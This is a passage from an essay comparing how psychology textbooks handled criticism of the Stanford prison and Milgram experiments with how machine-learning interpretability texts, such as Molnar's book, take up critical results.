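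Griggs (2014), in *Coverage of the Stanford Prison Experiment in Introductory Psychology Textbooks*, analysed 13 books. Eleven described the experiment, five of them without any criticism, and PsyPost reports that the criticism in the other six was very brief. Bartels (2015), in *The Stanford prison experiment in introductory psychology textbooks*, examined 14 books and also found very little discussion of the experiment's problems.

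Griggs and Whitehead (2015), in *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments*, did the same for an even more famous study. In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell participants to give another person what looked like electric shocks. From 2011 on, researchers who had searched Milgram's archive and repeated parts of the experiment published serious new criticisms. The experimenter had often departed from his script to pressure participants, and about 600 of them left the laboratory believing they had hurt someone. In an unpublished analysis, Milgram's assistant found that participants who believed the shocks were real were the most likely to disobey.

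Griggs and Whitehead checked ten social psychology textbooks, nearly the whole American market, with copyright dates from 2012 to 2015. None discussed the new criticisms, although the books gave the experiments 7.4 pages on average. One book cited a paper whose main finding was that participants refused whenever they got a direct order, but cited it for a different point, about participants who worried about the victim. Similarly, Molnar's bibliography lists the comparison by Flora and colleagues, but his attribution chapters never cite it. In both cases, counting citations would have wrongly suggested that the textbook had taken up the paper's findings.

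General introductory psychology books did better. Of the four that Griggs and Whitehead checked, three had come out late enough to include the archive research, and two of those did, although such books typically give Milgram about half as much space. The sample is tiny, but Griggs had found a similar pattern for the prison experiment. Of the books without a social psychologist on the author team, 57% included criticism, compared with 25% of the others. With 11 books, these percentages must be four of seven and one of four. That makes five books, but six were reported to contain some criticism. If the missing book had a social psychologist on its author team, the 25% would become 50%.

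Griggs and Whitehead take into account the gap between when a textbook is written and its copyright date, which affects any study of this kind. A textbook can come out up to a year before its copyright date, and final editing and production usually add three to six months. Two of the books dated 2014 went on sale in early 2013, months before the American edition of Gina Perry's book on Milgram's archive. Their authors could have used her findings only if they knew of the Australian edition of May 2012, so judging by the copyright year alone makes them look slower than they were.

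Molnar does better than most of these psychology authors, since he reports three of the four results, but his older passages have similarly stayed in print. Griggs and Whitehead found inaccurate accounts of the murder of Kitty Genovese, a standard story about bystanders who fail to help, seven years after other researchers had exposed the errors. Molnar's third edition keeps the second edition's misleading list of methods in the constant-shift experiment.

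Psychologists have also found a fairer way to choose which topics to check in textbooks. According to PsyPost's *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*, Brown and Ferguson asked 393 professors to name topics that textbooks cover badly, and drew 11 topics from the 34 replies. The reply rate was under 9%, but the choice did not depend only on the researchers' own opinions. The four results in the table are well known, so less famous results probably take longer to reach textbooks or never do.

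### Possible causes

The effort of revising a book best explains the length of Molnar's delays, because two of the three equal the wait for the next edition. It does not explain why some results were left out. The disagreement study had been public for 37 months when the third edition came out, but the edition omitted it, and so did lecturers who can change their slides every year.

Molnar's chapter template may explain that gap. A result about one method fits in a paragraph under that method's limitations. The disagreement study compares methods, so it has no obvious place in the template, and it is the only one of the four that Molnar omits. The theorem also covers several methods, but he could include its consequence for Shapley values under their limitations. Yet *Methods Overview*, a new chapter in 2025, had room for a result about comparing methods. The template also can't account for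 the courses, which don't use it.

Results that are hard to state briefly do not seem to have reached teaching texts more slowly. If they had, the theorem would have come last and the disagreement study first, since its finding, that popular methods often rank the features differently, is the easiest of the four to state. Molnar included the theorem but left out its conditions, so difficulty seems to affect how accurately authors report a result more than whether they report it. In psychology, textbook authors may leave out criticism because they expect it to spoil a compelling story, a suggestion reported in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Lack of space does not seem to be the reason, since Milgram's share of the pages has grown.

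Objections have not kept results out of teaching texts either. The randomisation tests have drawn the most objections of the four results and are the most widely taught. Most lecturers and authors who cover them leave out the objections. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls passing the random-weights test a necessary condition for any explanation method, two years after Yona and Greenfeld argued that a sound method can fail it on ordinary images. It probably helps that students can run the test with a few lines of code, which is harder with a rigged model and impossible with a proof.

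Griggs also considered whether authors might not know about the criticism. Molnar probably does, since he lists a paper on disagreement in his bibliography. He may instead regard such findings as a matter for researchers. In Mindful Modeler, he writes that he agrees with several criticisms of interpretation methods, "but mostly as guidance for future research".

Critics would probably first blame delays on an author's stake in the method. The psychology figures of 57% and 25% give this some support, as does the single closing slide that Guestrin, a co-inventor of LIME, gave to the limitations. But Lee, a co-inventor of SHAP, taught sanity checks the same year. Lakkaraju spends nine slides on rigged models, but her stake is in the negative result, because she helped write that paper.

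Molnar's position is more mixed. The second edition of his free textbook listed five drawbacks of SHAP. Five weeks after it came out, he answered readers' questions for DataTalks.Club (2022). He said the choice of method depends on the goal, and called Shapley values and SHAP "a good all-rounder". He later sold a book about SHAP that lists twice as many drawbacks as the free textbook, even though he had a commercial reason to play them down.
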